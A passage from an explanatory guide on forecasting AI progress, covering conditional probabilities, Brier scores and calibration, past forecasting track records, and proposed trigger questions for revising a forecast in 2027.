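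The difference arises because the conditions are linked. If AI becomes good enough quickly, firms have more reason to connect it to their records and trust it with the work. Multiplying the averages treats the conditions as independent, and the error grows with the number of steps. Ten conditions with an 80% chance each give 11% if they are independent, but 80% if they share a single cause, so that either all of them happen or none do. A sceptic can therefore make almost any forecast look very unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. The remedy is to estimate the probability of each step *given that all the earlier steps have happened*.

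The mistake barely changes the ability forecast, because the chance of having the context differs little between the scenarios. Multiplying the averages gives 48% instead of 49%.

The other mistake is to read an expected share as a probability. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance that AI will lead in 90% of the hours of digital work, and a 70% chance that it will lead in 40% of them. The expected share is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% = 55%, but the chance that AI leads in more than half of the hours is only 30%. For the same reason, the weighted success rate of 61% in the section on types of task isn't a 61% chance of a "yes".

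The Forecasting Research Institute made this mistake in print when it first presented its 23% figure for rapid AI progress as a probability. One critic compared the figure to an election model's prediction that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, since that candidate's chance of winning is certainly not 55%. AIgazine still describes experts as "putting 23% odds" on rapid progress.

### Scoring a forecast

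The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score means a more accurate forecast.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.15 better than one who says 60% if the event happens, and 0.45 worse if it doesn't. Saying 90% therefore scores better on average only if such events happen more than 75% of the time. Forecasters can't improve their expected score by stating a probability they don't believe.

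A Brier score rewards calibration and resolution, as *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) explains in its instructions to AI models. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. Suppose half of 100 events happen. A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. Another says 80% for 50 of the events, of which 40 happen, and 20% for the other 50, of which 10 happen. This second forecaster is just as well calibrated but gets a better (lower) score of 0.16.

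Superforecasters typically score 0.15 to 0.20 on questions like those on prediction markets, and their stated probabilities are off by only about three to five percentage points on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025). But scores depend on how hard the questions are, so comparisons are fair only between people who answered the same ones.

The worked forecast of 49% will score 0.26 if the answer is "yes" and 0.24 if it is "no". Neither score would show whether 49% was sensible. A bolder forecast would get a more extreme score, but a single score would not show whether that forecast was sensible either.

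Even 20 questions are rather few for telling a well-calibrated forecaster from an overconfident one. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance to each of 20 independent events, usually between 13 and 19 of them will happen. If an overconfident forecaster gives 80% to events that each really have a 60% chance, at least 13 of the 20 will still happen about 42% of the time. With 100 questions, the two forecasters are easy to tell apart. A forecaster who answers 50 one-year questions in 2027 and another 50 in 2028 would have that many by the time the worked forecast is settled.

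### What short-range questions have shown

Forecasters have already made some large errors on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews a 2022 tournament in which few people expected an AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. On that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and subject experts gave 24.6%. Treated as four yes-or-no questions, these forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.82 and 0.58, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% each time.

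Four related questions are weak evidence of anyone's general forecasting skill, and the same people were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across the tournament's 38 settled questions, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than its typical member's, but it didn't beat the extended trend either. Anyone who keeps a record of their forecasts would therefore benefit from scoring the extended trend alongside them.

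Forecasts for 2025 were better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people, most of whom expected rapid progress. The median forecast was almost exactly right on a test of machine-learning research (forecast 1.1, actual 1.13) and on very hard mathematics (40%, actual 40.7%). It was too low on computer use (60%, actual 72.6%) and hacking (62%, actual 82%).

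They were less accurate about what AI would change in the world. They underestimated the AI companies' revenue and expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did. Three yes-or-no questions about whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings all resolved "yes", after median forecasts of 60%, 30% and 65%. Those three forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% on all three.

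Ajeya Cotra came third out of the 421 but still found a bias worth correcting. She reports on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for revenue.

A good short-range record doesn't prove that somebody is right about 2029. In the tournament, accuracy on the settled questions was almost uncorrelated with people's views on long-term risks. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report mostly drafted by language models and checked by people, lists the lack of any settled forecasts of artificial general intelligence among the field's main weaknesses. Short-range questions can show that events a forecaster gives an 80%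 chance a year ahead happen about 80% of the time. The results are also evidence that should move the long-range forecast, if the forecaster decides beforehand how far.

### Questions for 2027

Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which concrete events should trigger a reassessment, such as AI completing multi-week software projects by itself. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* is a useful model for writing these triggers, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, how much AI speeds up work, and public opinion. The questions below serve as triggers for revising the worked forecast. Each covers the period to 31 December 2027 unless stated otherwise, and the probabilities and revisions are again illustrative.

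| Question | Latest result | Chance of "yes" | Forecast after "yes" | Forecast after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability forecast, now 49% | | | | |
| Does an agent score at least 70% on the RLI, with human judges? | 41.3% | 60% | 54% | 42% |
| Would Epoch AI accept one model's work, as submitted, on at least 3 of the 11 tasks it used in autumn 2026? | None | 50% | 56% | 42% |
| In a published test with at least 300 real tasks of one kind, do AI agents make costly errors no more often than professionals? | No such test | 25% | 62% | 44% |
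| Does an autonomous AI team beat human-led model research with equal time and computing power? (State of AI Report's 2027 grading) | Not yet | 26% | 66% | 43% |
| Use forecast, now 7% | | | | |
| Does some agent, running on an unchanged model, fail half as often at unfamiliar tasks once it has spent a month working for customers? (State of AI Report's 2027 grading) | Not yet | 25% | 10% | 6% |
| Is American output per hour at least 4% higher in the third quarter of 2027 than a year earlier? | 2.4% | 10% | 16% | 6% |

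Two of these come from State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), part of a series that makes about ten predictions each year and grades them the following year. Another of its predictions reads, in full, "AGI 2027," which nobody can score without knowing what counts as AGI.

The revisions are calculated from the scenarios. Suppose the chance of an RLI score of 70% is 45% in the slow scenario, 60% in the middle one and 80% in the fast one. The overall chance is 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.80, or about 60%. If AI reaches that score, each scenario's new probability is its term in that sum divided by the total, which gives 22%, 45% and 33%. Putting these into the first table in place of 30%, 45% and 25% raises the forecast from 49% to 54%. If it doesn't, the forecast falls to 42%.

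You can check such a table by averaging the two possible forecasts, weighted by their chances. The average has to equal the present forecast, and here 0.6 × 54 + 0.4 × 42 is about 49.

The answer to the question about costly errors affects the chance that AI meets the standard, not the pace. A "yes" adds 15 percentage points to that chance in every scenario. That would change the forecast more than a record score on the RLI would, although it would get far less attention.

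A forecaster should work through the scenarios rather than add up the revisions. If the answers to the RLI, Epoch and autonomous-research questions were all "yes", working through the scenarios would give 73%, while adding would give 78%. Even 73% may be too high if a single new model caused all three results.

Some popular measures make poor questions because a forecaster may already be almost sure of the answer. In spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach an eight-hour time horizon at 80% success in 2028, and the median expert expected it in 2030. But the record doubled to 3.1 hours while the survey was open. Someone who now thinks AI is almost certain to reach eight hours by the end of 2027 would learn very little from seeing it happen.

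APEX-Agents, the test of banking, consulting and legal tasks, has a similar problem. The best score was 30% in February 2026, and Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists 75.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in September, on version 1.1 of the test. That leaves little room for higher scores, and the change of version makes it hard to tell how much of the rise came from better models.

The question should say that it is void if nobody runs the test in 2027, since counting a missing result as a "no" would lower the forecast without any evidence. It should also give the date on which somebody will look up the score. The Decoder reported July's RLI record as 16 percent, based on a first figure of 16.1% that later became 15.8%, so the answer to a question with a 16% threshold would have depended on when somebody checked.

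### Signs of a badly kept forecast

A moving deadline is the easiest fault to spot. Moving a date is fine if new evidence justifies it and the old forecast stays on file as a miss. If only the newest date is kept, the forecaster seems never to have been wrong. Someone who has said "within two years" with 80% confidence every year since 2022 has three expired forecasts by the end of 2026, each with a Brier score of 0.64.

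Definitions can also change after the result. In 2023 the State of AI Report predicted that a large AI company would move into chips designed for running models. According to its scorecard, the 2024 edition broadened the wording to "acquires or builds", and the prediction counts as a hit. The report scored another prediction, about an investigation into the misuse of AI in the 2024 election, as "partial" with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time", when it should have left the prediction open. We only know about these cases because the report publishes its reasons, which few forecasters do.

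Its overall record is 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, which State of AI Report (2026) gives as 48% on full hits or 57% with half credit for partials. We can't tell how good that is, because the scorecard gives no probabilities. A 48% hit rate would be excellent for bold predictions with a 30% chance each, but poor for safe ones with an 80% chance.

Some forecasters revise only after AI successes, and others only after failures, so their logs contain only one kind of entry. November 2026 is a convenient test, because Fable 5.2 more than doubled the RLI record that month but failed to meet Epoch's standard. A log that doesn't record both results is incomplete.

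It is also a bad sign when forecasters can tell which way they will move next, and the right response is to make that revision now. In FutureSearch's comparison of timelines, the writer admitted to having a fair idea of the direction of the next revision.
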